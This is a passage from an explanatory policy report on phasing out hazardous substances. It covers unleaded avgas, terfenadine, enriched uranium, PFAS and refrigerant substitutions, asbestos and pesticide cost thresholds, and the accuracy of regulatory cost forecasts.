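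Lower-octane unleaded grades already suit most low-performance engines. According to de Vries (2026), in *The FAA Just Set a Date to End Leaded Fuel*, a minority of aircraft with high-compression, turbocharged engines need higher octane, and they burn a disproportionate share of the fuel. If every airport could supply two grades, the simpler aircraft could switch to unleaded fuel first. But most airports may be unable to offer more than one grade of aviation gasoline, so they need a fuel that suits nearly everyone who lands there.

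Congress has reinforced this dependence on a single fuel. According to the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), an airport that offered 100LL in 2022 must keep it available through 2030. The FAA adds that the duty ends earlier if a replacement meets criteria in the 2024 law. An airport that wants to sell unleaded fuel before then generally needs a second tank or truck. The rule keeps pilots from being stranded but makes early adoption more expensive. Only 212 airports offer any unleaded alternative, according to *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, published by the pilots' association AOPA.

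Congress told the FAA to take the steps needed to eliminate leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or the end of 2032 in Alaska, where many communities depend on piston aircraft. A ban still requires rulemaking, which the FAA expects to begin only after it has compared the candidate fuels and gathered some experience of their use. The agency's deputy administrator called the schedule aggressive (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*).

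Pilots had hoped for a drop-in unleaded fuel that would require no changes to their aircraft or paperwork. The FAA has concluded that this is not feasible, partly because the specification for 100LL includes properties that an unleaded fuel cannot have. Such a fuel therefore fails the specification even if it keeps an engine running safely. Industry researchers had evaluated 279 experimental fuels before the FAA's own testing programme began in 2014. That programme also found no feasible unleaded fuel that met the specification and suited every engine.

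The FAA now judges unleaded fuels by whether particular engines and aircraft can use them safely. The table shows where the three high-octane candidates stood in the summer of 2026, according to the FAA and AOPA. A fleet authorisation lets owners of eligible aircraft use a fuel without buying a separate approval.

| Fuel and developer | Aircraft approvals | Fuel specification |
|---|---|---|
| G100UL, General Aviation Modifications, Inc. (GAMI) | All spark-ignition aeroplane engines and nearly all aeroplanes; helicopters in progress | GAMI's own |
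| 100R, Swift Fuels | More than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 aircraft models; fleet authorisation expected in 2027 | Industry production standard |
| UL100E, LyondellBasell and VP Racing | Still in testing; fleet authorisation expected in 2027 | Industry test standard |

In October, Europe's aviation regulator extended existing US approvals of 100R to more aircraft and engines (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe*). The next US tests of 100R will focus on higher-compression engines (Ryan, 2026, *Swift Plans Seven-Engine 100R Testing at FAA Technical Center*). These engines are the main reason a lower-octane fuel is not an adequate substitute.

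Approval has not led to wide acceptance of G100UL. GAMI obtained approval for its use in aeroplanes in 2022 and has produced more than a million gallons, but only four airports were selling the fuel in the summer of 2026. For this type of approval, the FAA does not require performance equivalent to 100LL or check whether the fuel suits pipelines, tanks and trucks. Airports and fuel sellers also tend to prefer an industry specification that other experts have reviewed, which GAMI is now seeking.

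Laboratory testing and approval did not settle how well G100UL and UL94 perform, and users have also reported problems with both fuels. The aircraft maker Cirrus linked G100UL to deteriorating tank sealant in 2024, and a California mechanic reported damaged paint and swollen rubber seals. The FAA warns that causes are hard to establish because each problem involves a particular combination of fuel, engine and aircraft. The University of North Dakota reported wear to engine valve seats in 2023 with UL94, a lower-octane fuel, and the engine maker Lycoming found that UL94 may contribute to this wear under certain conditions.

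The three candidates may also be incompatible with each other. Each developer designed its fuel to mix with 100LL, but none supports mixing it with the other unleaded fuels. If neighbouring airports choose different fuels, a pilot may find no usable fuel along a planned route. The FAA plans to test mixtures and to leave the choice of fuel to the market. De Vries quotes AOPA's acting co-president, Katie Pribyl, who called relying on the market "probably not realistic" and wanted the FAA to help the industry agree on one fuel.

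The FAA also has not defined how much unleaded fuel would be enough. *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others* (Ryan, 2026) points out that the plan contains no measure of production, number of airports or geographic coverage for deciding that a replacement is "available". The FAA estimates that new production can take more than two years to start. It does not expect to finish the period of early market experience until mid-to-late 2028, which would leave little more than two years for the national change.

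Congress also required the FAA to avoid harming the "safe and efficient operation" of the fleet. Read strictly, this requirement is close to the zero-loss threshold that the EU judges rejected for pigments. Such a threshold is easier to justify here because an engine that fails in flight can kill people, but the requirement need not rule out every inconvenience. Virtually all aircraft will need a new placard, a flight manual addition and a logbook entry, and some may need new pistons, different ignition timing or a new engine. The FAA does not yet know how many aircraft will need such work or what it will cost.

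### Terfenadine

Aviation regulators are waiting for a substitute that suits almost everyone. US drug regulators had such a substitute for terfenadine, an antihistamine sold as Seldane. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved terfenadine in 1985, and its main advantage was relieving hay fever without making people drowsy.

The liver normally converts terfenadine almost completely into fexofenadine, which provides most of the allergy relief. Liver disease and certain other medicines, including the antibiotic erythromycin and the antifungal ketoconazole, can slow this conversion. Unconverted terfenadine then builds up in the blood and can cause a fatal heart rhythm disturbance. In 1992 the FDA required a prominent warning against taking terfenadine with these medicines. It kept the drug on the market because most patients could take it safely, and doctors and pharmacists could in principle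 prevent the dangerous combinations.

In July 1996 the FDA approved fexofenadine itself, under the name Allegra, so patients could take the useful compound directly and avoid terfenadine's risk. In January 1997 the FDA proposed to withdraw approval of terfenadine, saying that fexofenadine offered essentially the same benefit without the heart risk. Terfenadine had not become more dangerous, but drug regulators weigh a medicine's risks against its benefits, and with a safer substitute available, terfenadine's benefit no longer justified its risk.

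Fexofenadine was an unusually good substitute because patients taking terfenadine had effectively been using it all along. Loratadine, another non-drowsy antihistamine without the same heart warning, had been on the US market since 1993, but the FDA did not act against terfenadine then. Patients can respond differently to different antihistamines, so it was harder to argue that loratadine would work for everyone who relied on terfenadine.

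Even so, the first version of fexofenadine did not replace the manufacturer's other terfenadine product, which also contained a decongestant. The manufacturer agreed to stop selling both terfenadine products after the FDA approved a matching fexofenadine combination in December 1997, and distribution ended in early 1998. It also made fexofenadine, so it could move its customers to the replacement without losing them to a competitor.

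### Highly enriched uranium

Some materials are hazardous mainly because someone could steal and misuse them. A group with enough highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, could make a nuclear weapon. Many research reactors were designed for uranium enriched to about 90%, because a small core of it can produce neutrons at high intensity.

The substitute is uranium enriched to just under 20%. Each gram contains far fewer uranium-235 atoms, so engineers have to pack more uranium into the same space, and the extra uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons. A converted reactor may therefore deliver fewer neutrons to an experiment. Researchers can sometimes compensate by running the experiment longer or redesigning the core, but the most powerful reactors need denser fuels that take many years to develop and test.

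Reactors also make molybdenum-99, which decays into the isotope that hospitals use most often for medical scans. Producers obtain it by irradiating small pieces of uranium, called targets. With low-enriched targets, they have to process more uranium for the same output and create more waste. The molybdenum-99 works equally well in a scan, so patients need not notice the producer's loss of performance.

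US law has repeatedly tied restrictions on highly enriched uranium to the supply of a replacement. Since 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required the research reactors it licenses to convert once suitable fuel and federal funding are available, with an exception for reactors that serve a unique purpose. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 extended the approach to exports. The NRC could license an export of highly enriched uranium for a foreign research reactor only if:

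- the reactor could not use a low-enriched fuel or target;
- the recipient promised to switch when it could;
- the United States was actively developing a replacement for that reactor.

These conditions let a reactor keep operating while requiring its operator and the US government to work towards a change. In 2005 Congress relaxed them for medical isotope producers in five countries because it was concerned about the supply to hospitals. The American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012 scheduled those exports to end seven years after it became law. The Secretary of Energy could postpone the date by certifying that the world was not producing enough molybdenum-99 without highly enriched uranium, and did so in January 2020. In December 2021 the Secretaries of Energy and Health certified that supply was sufficient, and the export ban took effect in January 2022.

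This law defined availability more clearly than the FAA has for fuel. Officials had to judge whether there was enough molybdenum-99 for American patients, and the law limited how long they could delay the ban. A producer could not keep the exports going simply by showing that its own conversion was late.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that supports conversions, counts more than 100 reactors and isotope facilities worldwide that have either converted or shut down. This total is good evidence that less of the material is in civilian use, but weaker evidence that the substitute performs well, because it includes facilities that shut down instead of converting. The remaining US users include high-performance reactors in Missouri, Massachusetts, Maryland, Idaho and Tennessee, which are waiting for new fuels. Unlike aircraft at a small airport, reactors do not draw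 fuel from a shared tank, so the easier ones could convert decades ago without waiting for the most demanding.

### Caesium-137 in blood irradiators

Hospitals and blood banks irradiate some blood to disable white cells that could attack a patient with a weak immune system. Many have used machines containing caesium-137, usually as caesium chloride, a powder that dissolves in water. A thief could spread the powder with explosives and contaminate a large area.

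X-ray machines can treat blood as effectively as caesium machines, but the two differ in daily use. A caesium source emits radiation for decades without electricity, while an X-ray machine needs power, cooling and replacement tubes. A hospital with only one machine also needs a plan for breakdowns. Maintenance contracts and backup arrangements can deal with most of these drawbacks.

In 2011 the NRC decided not to require early replacement, citing the extra security measures it had already imposed and a lack of disposal capacity for the old sources. Congress instead used incentives, setting a goal in the defence authorisation act for 2019 of eliminating caesium chloride blood irradiators in the United States by the end of 2027. Participation is voluntary, and the government can pay for removing the old source and part of the cost of a new machine.

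The goal does not cover caesium irradiators used for research. Their X-ray replacements emit lower-energy radiation, which penetrates less deeply and can affect cells differently. A laboratory that switches may have to recalibrate its doses and repeat earlier experiments before it can compare new results with old ones. An X-ray machine that can replace a caesium source for irradiating blood may therefore be a poor substitute for the same kind of source in a long-running study.

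## Whether the substitute is safer

Removing a hazardous component reduces harm only if its replacement causes less. LEDs were almost certainly safer than mercury lamps, but many other substitutes are close chemical relatives of the substances they replace, or are too new for anyone to have studied their long-term effects.

### Net risk reduction

The quantity that matters is the net risk reduction:

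*net risk reduction = harm avoided from the old component − harm added by its replacement − harm from lost performance*

In an invented example, a solvent for cleaning metal parts kills 50 workers a year. A substitute is 90% less toxic per litre, so it would kill 5 if workshops used the same amount. Because it dissolves grease less well, they use three times as much, and it kills 15. Some parts stay dirty and fail in service, killing another 10 people. Banning the original solvent therefore saves 25 lives a year, instead of the 45 expected from toxicity alone.

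The result also depends on what the ban is compared with. Suppose ventilation would prevent 60% of the deaths from either solvent's fumes.

| Option | Deaths from fumes | Deaths from failed parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old solvent, no ventilation | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Substitute, no ventilation | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Old solvent, ventilation | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Substitute, ventilation | 6 | 10 | 16 |

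Switching solvents without ventilation causes five more deaths a year than keeping the old solvent and ventilating. If workshops ventilate in either case, switching saves four lives, less than a tenth of the original estimate.

### The substitutes for asbestos

When EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, it declined to assess the harm from substitutes, even where the likely substitutes were known carcinogens. It said it was more concerned about asbestos than about the replacement fibres, and that it should not delay action on a well-recognised, serious hazard until it had fully quantified the risk of every substitute. The Fifth Circuit overturned the ban partly for this reason, writing that "a death is a death" whether asbestos or a toxic substitute causes it.

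Asbestos-free brakes might not have worked as well as the brakes they replaced. A study that EPA commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers found it unclear whether substitutes were safe, especially as replacement parts. Manufacturers were already designing new cars around asbestos-free brakes, and the judges thought a ban looked reasonable for those cars. Older cars had brake systems designed for asbestos, and fitting them with other materials might have caused more fatal crashes. EPA expected the highway safety agency to regulate the new brakes soon, but the judges pointed out that regulation would not solve the problem if it was technical.

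With water pipes, the concern was cancer. EPA estimated that banning asbestos-cement pipe would save about three lives over thirteen years. The most likely replacement was PVC, which is made from vinyl chloride, a human carcinogen. EPA acknowledged that the individual cancer risk from producing PVC might equal the risk from producing asbestos pipe. In separate work, it had estimated up to twenty deaths a year from PVC plants, which strict controls might reduce to one.

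The judges compared those twenty deaths with the fraction of a life that the pipe ban would save each year. This comparison is misleading because PVC plants also supply many other products. The relevant figure was the number of additional deaths from the extra PVC needed for pipes, which EPA had not calculated.

EPA was right about delay. Scientists have usually studied an old hazard for longer than its replacement, so requiring complete figures on both would favour whatever is already in use. But even without complete figures, EPA could have made a high estimate of each substitute's harm and checked whether asbestos was still worse. It probably would have been for new cars, but EPA's own statements left this in doubt where the substitute was PVC pipe.

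The Fifth Circuit required EPA only to weigh credible evidence of a substitute's harm once somebody presented it, not to find and test every substitute. That is a reasonable rule, though makers of the old product have an interest in finding such evidence. Weighing it can delay a phase-out, but an agency can limit the delay by asking how much harm the evidence implies, since almost every substitute does some harm.

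### Bisphenol A and bisphenol S

A regrettable substitution replaces a hazardous component with one that proves as harmful or worse. The Government of Canada gives chlorinated solvents and flame retardants as examples. Another example is the replacement of bisphenol A with bisphenol S in many shop receipts.

Scientists had known since 1936 that bisphenol A mimics oestrogen. Appleton, a large US maker of receipt paper, replaced it with bisphenol S in 2006. By 2005 Japanese researchers had reported that bisphenol S also showed oestrogenic activity in cell tests. But there were few animal studies of bisphenol S and little information about human exposure, so a company could easily treat the lack of evidence as a sign that it was safe.

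The evidence about bisphenol S came after the switch from bisphenol A. In 2012 researchers reported finding bisphenol S in about four-fifths of urine samples from the United States and seven Asian countries. In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies, most of them on cells, and concluded that bisphenol S was about as hormonally active as bisphenol A. This undermines the reason for the switch, although hormonal activity in cells does not establish how much harm receipts do to cashiers. In 2023 the European Union listed bisphenol S as a substance of very high concern, citing reproductive toxicity and hormone disruption.

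### Long-chain PFAS and GenX

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are synthetic chemicals with carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry. The European Commission's *PFAS pollution* explains that they repel water and grease, withstand heat and do not degrade easily in the environment. Manufacturers used one of them, PFOA, which has a chain of eight carbon atoms, to make non-stick coatings. PFOA stays in the human body for years. In 2006 the EPA and eight companies agreed to eliminate PFOA and related long-chain chemicals by 2015.

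DuPont replaced PFOA with a smaller molecule, now usually called GenX after the process that uses it. GenX leaves the body much faster than PFOA. But in 2009 EPA suspected, because GenX resembled PFOA, that it would persist in the environment and might be toxic. The agency allowed production on condition that DuPont captured 99% of releases and carried out more tests.

In one of those tests, a two-year study that ended in 2013, rats given GenX developed tumours of the liver, pancreas and testicles. Other scientists discovered the exposure by sampling the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, downstream of the factory. In 2016 they reported an average of 631 nanograms of GenX per litre at a drinking water intake, and found that the treatment plant removed very little of it. Chemours, which had taken over the factory from DuPont, said that it had been releasing the chemical since about 1980 as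 a by-product of another process. Some of the pollution therefore began before the substitution, and EPA's conditions on the new product had not prevented it.

In some years EPA's assessments have made GenX look more toxic than PFOA, and in others less toxic. EPA sets a reference dose for each chemical, which is the daily amount it expects people can take in over a lifetime without appreciable harm. A lower reference dose means a more toxic chemical.

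| Chemical and year of assessment | Reference dose, nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day |
|---|---|
| PFOA, 2016 | 20 |
| GenX, 2021 | 3 |
| PFOA, 2024 | 0.03 |

By EPA's figures, GenX looked about seven times as toxic as PFOA in 2021, but in 2024 PFOA looked a hundred times as toxic as GenX, because EPA had by then based its PFOA figure on studies of people. The GenX figure still comes from animal studies, so the two are not fully comparable. On present evidence, the switch from PFOA to GenX probably reduced toxicity, but it left another persistent chemical in drinking water, which carbon filters remove less effectively than PFOA.

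### From CFCs to HFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were themselves a safer substitute. Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks could kill people in their homes. CFCs are neither flammable nor very toxic, and they hardly react with anything. That stability lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the released chlorine destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered this mechanism in 1974, more than forty years after the switch, so nobody could have tested for it in 1930.

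Chemists knew much more by the next two substitutions. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen, so most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere, but the rest still carries some chlorine there. The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol called HCFCs "transitional substances" in 1990 and later scheduled them for phase-out. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases.

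The table lists one refrigerant of each kind and a newer one, a hydrofluoroolefin (HFO). The figures for the first three are those used in the Montreal Protocol.

| Refrigerant | Ozone depletion per kilogram (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming over 100 years per kilogram (CO₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | less than 1 |

No gas was worse than the one before it on either measure, so the replacements were not regrettable in the strict sense. But HFC emissions grew quickly as air conditioning spread, and in 2009 Guus Velders and colleagues projected that without controls they would add warming equivalent to 9–19% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. When companies adopted HFCs, scientists already knew that these gases warm the climate, but the projections showed that a small harm per kilogram could add up to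 a large one as use grew.

Governments responded by adopting the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in October 2016, and it took effect in 2019. It requires countries to cut HFC consumption by 80–85% from their group's baseline. Most richer countries began in 2019 and reach their final level in 2036, while the last group of developing countries has until 2047. The amendment phases HFCs down rather than out, since countries may continue to consume the remaining 15–20%.

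HFO-1234yf has replaced HFC-134a in most new cars. It breaks down within weeks, almost entirely into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Rain washes TFA into rivers and groundwater, and no known natural process removes it at a useful rate. Germany proposed in 2025 that the EU classify TFA as toxic to reproduction. Other candidates include ammonia, which is toxic, and propane, which is flammable, so engineers are again weighing the dangers that CFCs were introduced to avoid.

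### Alternatives assessment before a ban

One way to avoid a regrettable substitution is to compare the candidates before restricting the old chemical. The review published by the Government of Canada describes this procedure, called alternatives assessment, in six steps:

1. Define the component's function, the candidates and the rules for deciding between them.
2. Compare their hazards and the exposure they are likely to cause.
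3. Check whether each performs well enough.
4. Check whether each is affordable.
5. Consider other effects over the life cycle, such as energy use and climate change.
6. Choose one, or start developing something better if none is acceptable.

A conventional risk assessment determines whether exposure to one chemical is safe enough, while an alternatives assessment compares feasible options to find the safer one. The comparison can be made without an exact figure for the harm each option does, which addresses much of EPA's worry about delay in the asbestos case.

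The procedure would have caught some of the problems described above. An assessor comparing hazards in 2006 would have found a cell study suggesting that bisphenol S could be harmful and little evidence that it was safe. The fifth step would cover the climate effect of HFCs. No assessor in 1930 would have foreseen the effect of CFCs on ozone, although a rule that counted persistence against a chemical might have made engineers more cautious about releasing CFCs in such large quantities.

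An assessment may also find no good substitute. EPA compared 19 chemical alternatives to bisphenol A in receipt paper and reported in 2014 that none was clearly safer. By then, bisphenol S had been in receipts for years. An earlier result would have been a reason to consider non-chemical alternatives, such as electronic receipts.

Governments seldom require an alternatives assessment. The Canadian review found more than 30 policies with provisions on substitution, but only a small subset required or encouraged an assessment. It recommends that any restriction on a priority toxic chemical come with an assessment, that the assessment start long before the restriction, and that the policy define "safer". A substitute that is less toxic but more persistent can pass or fail depending on that definition.

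### Restricting a whole class

The other remedy is a class restriction, which covers a group of similar chemicals so that a manufacturer cannot replace a banned one with a close relative. The largest attempt so far is the EU's proposed restriction on PFAS, which covers around 14,000 chemicals according to *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) puts the number of existing PFAS at about 10,000, of which companies make and use more than 1,400. Estimates vary with the definition of the class, but even 1,400 are too many to assess one at a time at the usual speed. The auditors found that the EU had been among the first to act against harmful PFAS and that many were still unregulated. As recently as December 2026, *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne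 longue (C9 à C21)*, by the French campaign group Générations Futures, reported that the EU had added one more family of long-chain PFAS to its list of persistent pollutants.

The proposal defines the class by structure, covering nearly every substance with a carbon atom that carries two or three fluorine atoms and no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. These substances or their breakdown products all persist in the environment. If a persistent chemical keeps escaping, its concentration keeps rising, and regulators cannot recover it if they later find that it is toxic. The case for acting before anyone has tested every member of the class is therefore much stronger than for a chemical that breaks down within days.

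Five national authorities announced the proposal in July 2021. Two committees of the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, then evaluated it:

- The risk committee adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026. It confirmed that PFAS are persistent and mobile, can build up in living things and cause certain health problems, and it considered existing rules insufficient to control emissions (ECHA (2026)). Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* adds that the committee found a restriction on the whole group justified by the risk.
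- The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*, a consultancy's account. Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos* (2026) reported that the experts favoured a ban with specific exceptions.

These opinions are advisory, and the proposal is not yet law. The European Commission has to draft the restriction, and the member states then vote on it. The draft was expected early in 2027 (Boursorama, *Polluants éternels*, 2026). Restricting a whole class at once may prevent a series of bad substitutions, but evaluating this proposal has already taken more than five years.

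The main objection to restricting a whole class is that some of its members may be harmless. Manufacturers make this argument for fluoropolymers, the solid plastics used in non-stick pans, seals and medical tubing. Fluoropolymer molecules are too large to enter cells, and the finished plastic is not very toxic. Critics reply that factories have used other PFAS, including PFOA and GenX, to make fluoropolymers, and that the plastic remains in the environment as waste. The objection is therefore sound as far as the risk to people using a pan is concerned, but weaker for the risk to people living downstream of the factory. If producers could make and dispose of a fluoropolymer without releasing other PFAS, its persistence would be the only remaining argument for restricting it.

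Opinion on refrigerants is similarly divided, because HFC-134a and HFO-1234yf both fall within the proposed class. The European Partnership for Energy and the Environment, an industry group, commissioned a study that favours building on the EU's existing law on fluorinated gases, with fewer leaks and more recycling (Climate Control News, *Report examines PFAS emissions*, 2026). Another study, paid for by environmental groups and summarised in the EEB's *Overlap is not duplication*, found that gaps in EU legislation allow the use of up to 40,000 tonnes of such gases a year. But the existing law mainly addresses warming, and a gas with almost no warming effect can still produce TFA, so better performance under that law would not by itself resolve concerns about PFAS.

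A restriction on a class of chemicals covers fewer harmless ones if it includes a hazard test. The EU took this approach in December 2024, when it banned bisphenol A in food packaging and other materials that touch food, with limited exceptions. The ban covers other bisphenols only if the EU has formally classified them as hazardous. This exempts harmless bisphenols, but it also means a harmful one may stay in use until it is classified. The EU classified bisphenol S in 2022, sixteen years after Appleton began using it in receipts.

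## How cost affects the decision

A substitute may be safe and work well but still cost too much, so the fourth premise of a phase-out is that the cost of switching is acceptable. Regulators seldom announce how much they would spend to prevent one death. Economists have tried to infer the figure from which products regulators banned and which they left on sale.

### What a phase-out costs

The most obvious cost is a higher price for the substitute. Oil refiners added lead to petrol from the 1920s because it raised the octane rating more cheaply than the alternatives. A substitute that performs worse can also add costs. For example, a crane painted without lead chromates needs repainting sooner. A firm may also face one-off conversion costs, such as buying new machinery, retraining staff or obtaining new safety approvals.

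Equipment is stranded when it still works but needs a banned component. A longer transition period reduces owners' losses from stranded equipment but harms more people. Suppose a factory pays $100,000 for a machine that lasts ten years and runs only on the old solvent. If the solvent is banned after four years, the factory loses six years of use, worth about $60,000 assuming the machine loses value evenly. Delaying the ban until year ten avoids that loss, but workers breathe the solvent for six more years.

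Official estimates leave out some costs. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, found that US agencies routinely count what firms and public bodies spend on equipment and operations. Agencies rarely count their own spending on monitoring and enforcement, and they do not count disrupted production or the time managers spend on compliance. They also omit or only partly count some savings, such as lower maintenance bills.

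### The asbestos bans

EPA's 1989 asbestos rule is unusually good evidence of how a regulator weighs cost, because the agency made many separate decisions about one substance at once. It considered 39 products, banned 27 and left 12 on the market. For 31 of the 39, it had estimated both the cost of a ban and the number of cancer cases a ban would avoid.

Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, used those 31 products to fit a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no decision. The model first gives each product a score:

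*score = 0.31 + 4.85 × cancer cases avoided − 0.099 × cost in millions of 1989 dollars*

It then converts the score to a probability using the normal distribution. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of a ban, a score of 1 means 84%, and a score of −1 means 16%. A ban was more likely when it would avoid more cases and less likely when it would cost more, and both effects were statistically significant.

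Avoiding one more cancer case raises the score by 4.85, and about $49 million of extra cost lowers it by the same amount. EPA therefore behaved roughly as if it would accept up to $49 million in costs to avoid one case. The 95% confidence interval for this implied threshold is about $37 million to $61 million.

The table applies the equation to four products.

| Product | Cost of ban, $ million | Cases avoided | Cost per case, $ million | Score | Probability of a ban | EPA's decision |
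|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet gaskets | 85.69 | 1.9973 | 43 | 1.51 | 93% | Banned |
| Asbestos thread and yarn | 159.15 | 0.6222 | 256 | −12.43 | Almost 0 | Allowed |
| Automatic transmission components | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 500 | 0.29 | 61% | Banned |
| Acetylene cylinders | 0.08 | 0.00003 | 2,667 | 0.30 | 62% | Allowed |

EPA banned sheet gaskets, which fell just below the threshold, and did not ban thread, which was far above it. It also banned transmission components at $500 million per case, but the whole ban cost only $200,000. The equation's constant of 0.31 gives any ban costing less than about $3 million a positive score, even if it saves nobody. However, that constant is not statistically different from zero, and EPA did not ban acetylene cylinders, although doing so would have cost even less. For products with very small markets, the model predicts EPA's decisions little better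 than chance.

The model predicts 27 of the 31 decisions correctly. It wrongly predicts bans on acetylene cylinders, asbestos packing and one type of gasket, giving each ban a probability above 50%. It also fails to predict the ban on asbestos-cement shingles, which EPA imposed at a cost of $77 million per case.

The model describes a pattern in the decisions. Writing for the research institute Resources for the Future, Van Houtven and Cropper stressed that they had no access to EPA's deliberations, so nobody should conclude that officials had $49 million in mind. The true threshold may also have been higher, for three reasons:

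- EPA discounted future costs but not future cancer cases, many of which would occur decades later. If every case came ten years after the ban, discounting at 3% a year would raise the threshold to $65 million.
- EPA assumed that all substitutes were harmless, which exaggerated the number of cases avoided.
- Its risk estimates may have been closer to the highest plausible figure than to the most likely one.

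Even $49 million is high. Researchers have used the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs to estimate the value of preventing one death at about $5 million. People may reasonably want more protection from a risk they did not choose, but Van Houtven and Cropper doubted that this could explain the $44 million difference.

The choice of threshold affected the cost of the asbestos rule much more than the number of cases it would avoid. By EPA's figures, the bans on twelve of the products each cost less than $5 million per case avoided. Banning only those twelve would have avoided about 185 cases for $42 million. Banning the other nine products with complete data avoided about 16 more cases and added $488 million, or roughly $31 million per case. Most of the 185 cases came from brakes, where the effect of substitutes on crashes was in doubt, so the true comparison is less favourable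 to the first group than these figures suggest. Still, EPA could have offered a rule with most of the benefit at less than a tenth of the cost, and the Fifth Circuit might have found it harder to object that the agency had given too little weight to cost.

### Pesticides and air pollutants

Van Houtven and Cropper found a similar threshold for pesticides. US law lets EPA cancel a pesticide for one crop and allow it on another. Between 1975 and 1989 the agency completed reviews of 19 suspected carcinogens used on food, covering 245 combinations of pesticide and crop, and cancelled 96 of them. Where EPA had estimated the cost of cancelling a use, the average was $2.9 million a year for the uses it cancelled and $15.7 million for those it allowed (in 1986 dollars).

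The decisions implied a value of about $52 million (in 1989 dollars) for each cancer case avoided among applicators, the workers who spray the crops and are the most exposed. This is close to the figure for asbestos, but the estimate is much less precise, with a standard error of $30 million. Adding comments from environmental and farming groups to the model improved its predictions without changing this value.

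The risk of cancer to people who eat the food hardly affected EPA's decisions, and the implied value of preventing a case was always below $100,000. Officials may have discounted this risk because they did not believe their own estimates. EPA's figures implied that benomyl, a fungicide, caused 200 cancers a year through macadamia nuts alone, but EPA had assumed that every nut carried the maximum legal residue, when most of the residue disappears before anyone eats the nuts.

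The pesticide data have large gaps. EPA had no estimate of the cancer risk to workers who mix and load pesticides for 69% of the combinations, and no cost estimate for about a third. It was less likely to ban a use when the dietary risk or the cost was unknown. The cost figures also covered only the first year after a ban, before farmers had time to find better alternatives. As with asbestos, EPA treated the substitutes as harmless.

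Some laws forbid regulators to consider cost. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required EPA to set limits on toxic air pollutants that protected health with an ample margin of safety, regardless of cost. Van Houtven and Cropper examined 40 sources of these pollutants and found that EPA considered cost anyway, valuing each cancer case avoided at about $15 million. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA could consider cost only after reducing the risk to an acceptable level. EPA then ignored cost where the most exposed person's cancer risk was above 1 in 10,000. At lower risks, it still valued each case avoided at about $15 million.

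At least before 1987, EPA was therefore willing to spend more per case under the two laws that required it to balance costs and benefits than under the one that forbade this. A duty to consider cost does not determine how much weight cost receives. Clark (1987) reported in *EPA's Use of Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the law let EPA take full account of its cost-benefit analyses in only 6 of the 15 major rules it had analysed since 1981.

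### Why forecasts of cost are often wrong

All these thresholds depend on costs that EPA forecast before it acted. Harrington and colleagues compared such forecasts with the costs researchers found afterwards for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, most of them American. They used only regulators' forecasts, because industry has an incentive to forecast high costs. They called a forecast accurate if the later figure was within the forecast's stated range or within 25% of the forecast.

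| What the regulator forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Forecasts of total cost were too high six times as often as they were too low, but this does not mean the rules were better value than regulators expected, because total cost also falls when fewer factories comply. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in total. If a new technique halves the price, the total falls to $10 million and the public still gets the full benefit. The total also falls to $10 million if half the factories ignore the rule, but then the public gets only half the benefit.

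In several cases, costs were lower than forecast because of innovation. When analysts estimated the cost of replacing CFCs in 1986, nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a. Within a few years, most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. PVC manufacturers introduced a better way of removing vinyl chloride from the finished resin within a year of the 1974 workplace rule on the chemical, and the direct cost of complying was 20–25% of the forecast.

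Technical progress is hard to forecast and sometimes doesn't happen. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, expected lead smelters to adopt cleaner processes after 1978. The one American smelter that used a leading candidate for such a process went bankrupt, and the industry relied largely on respirators and hygiene instead. Delay also makes it harder to compare forecast costs with actual ones. Industry had two years to look for alternatives to CFCs while EPA was developing its rule, so an immediate ban might have cost nearly as much as first forecast.

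A second cause is that some forecasts were too high even for the technology of the time. Regulators have reason to prefer a high estimate, because a court may overturn a rule whose cost they have underestimated. Much of their data also comes from the firms they regulate, which complain about estimates that are too low but have no reason to correct ones that are too high. Agencies also tend to soften a rule late in the process without recalculating its cost. In other cases, analysts misjudged the starting point. For example, OSHA overestimated how much asbestos workers were breathing before its 1972 rule, and therefore how much had to be removed.

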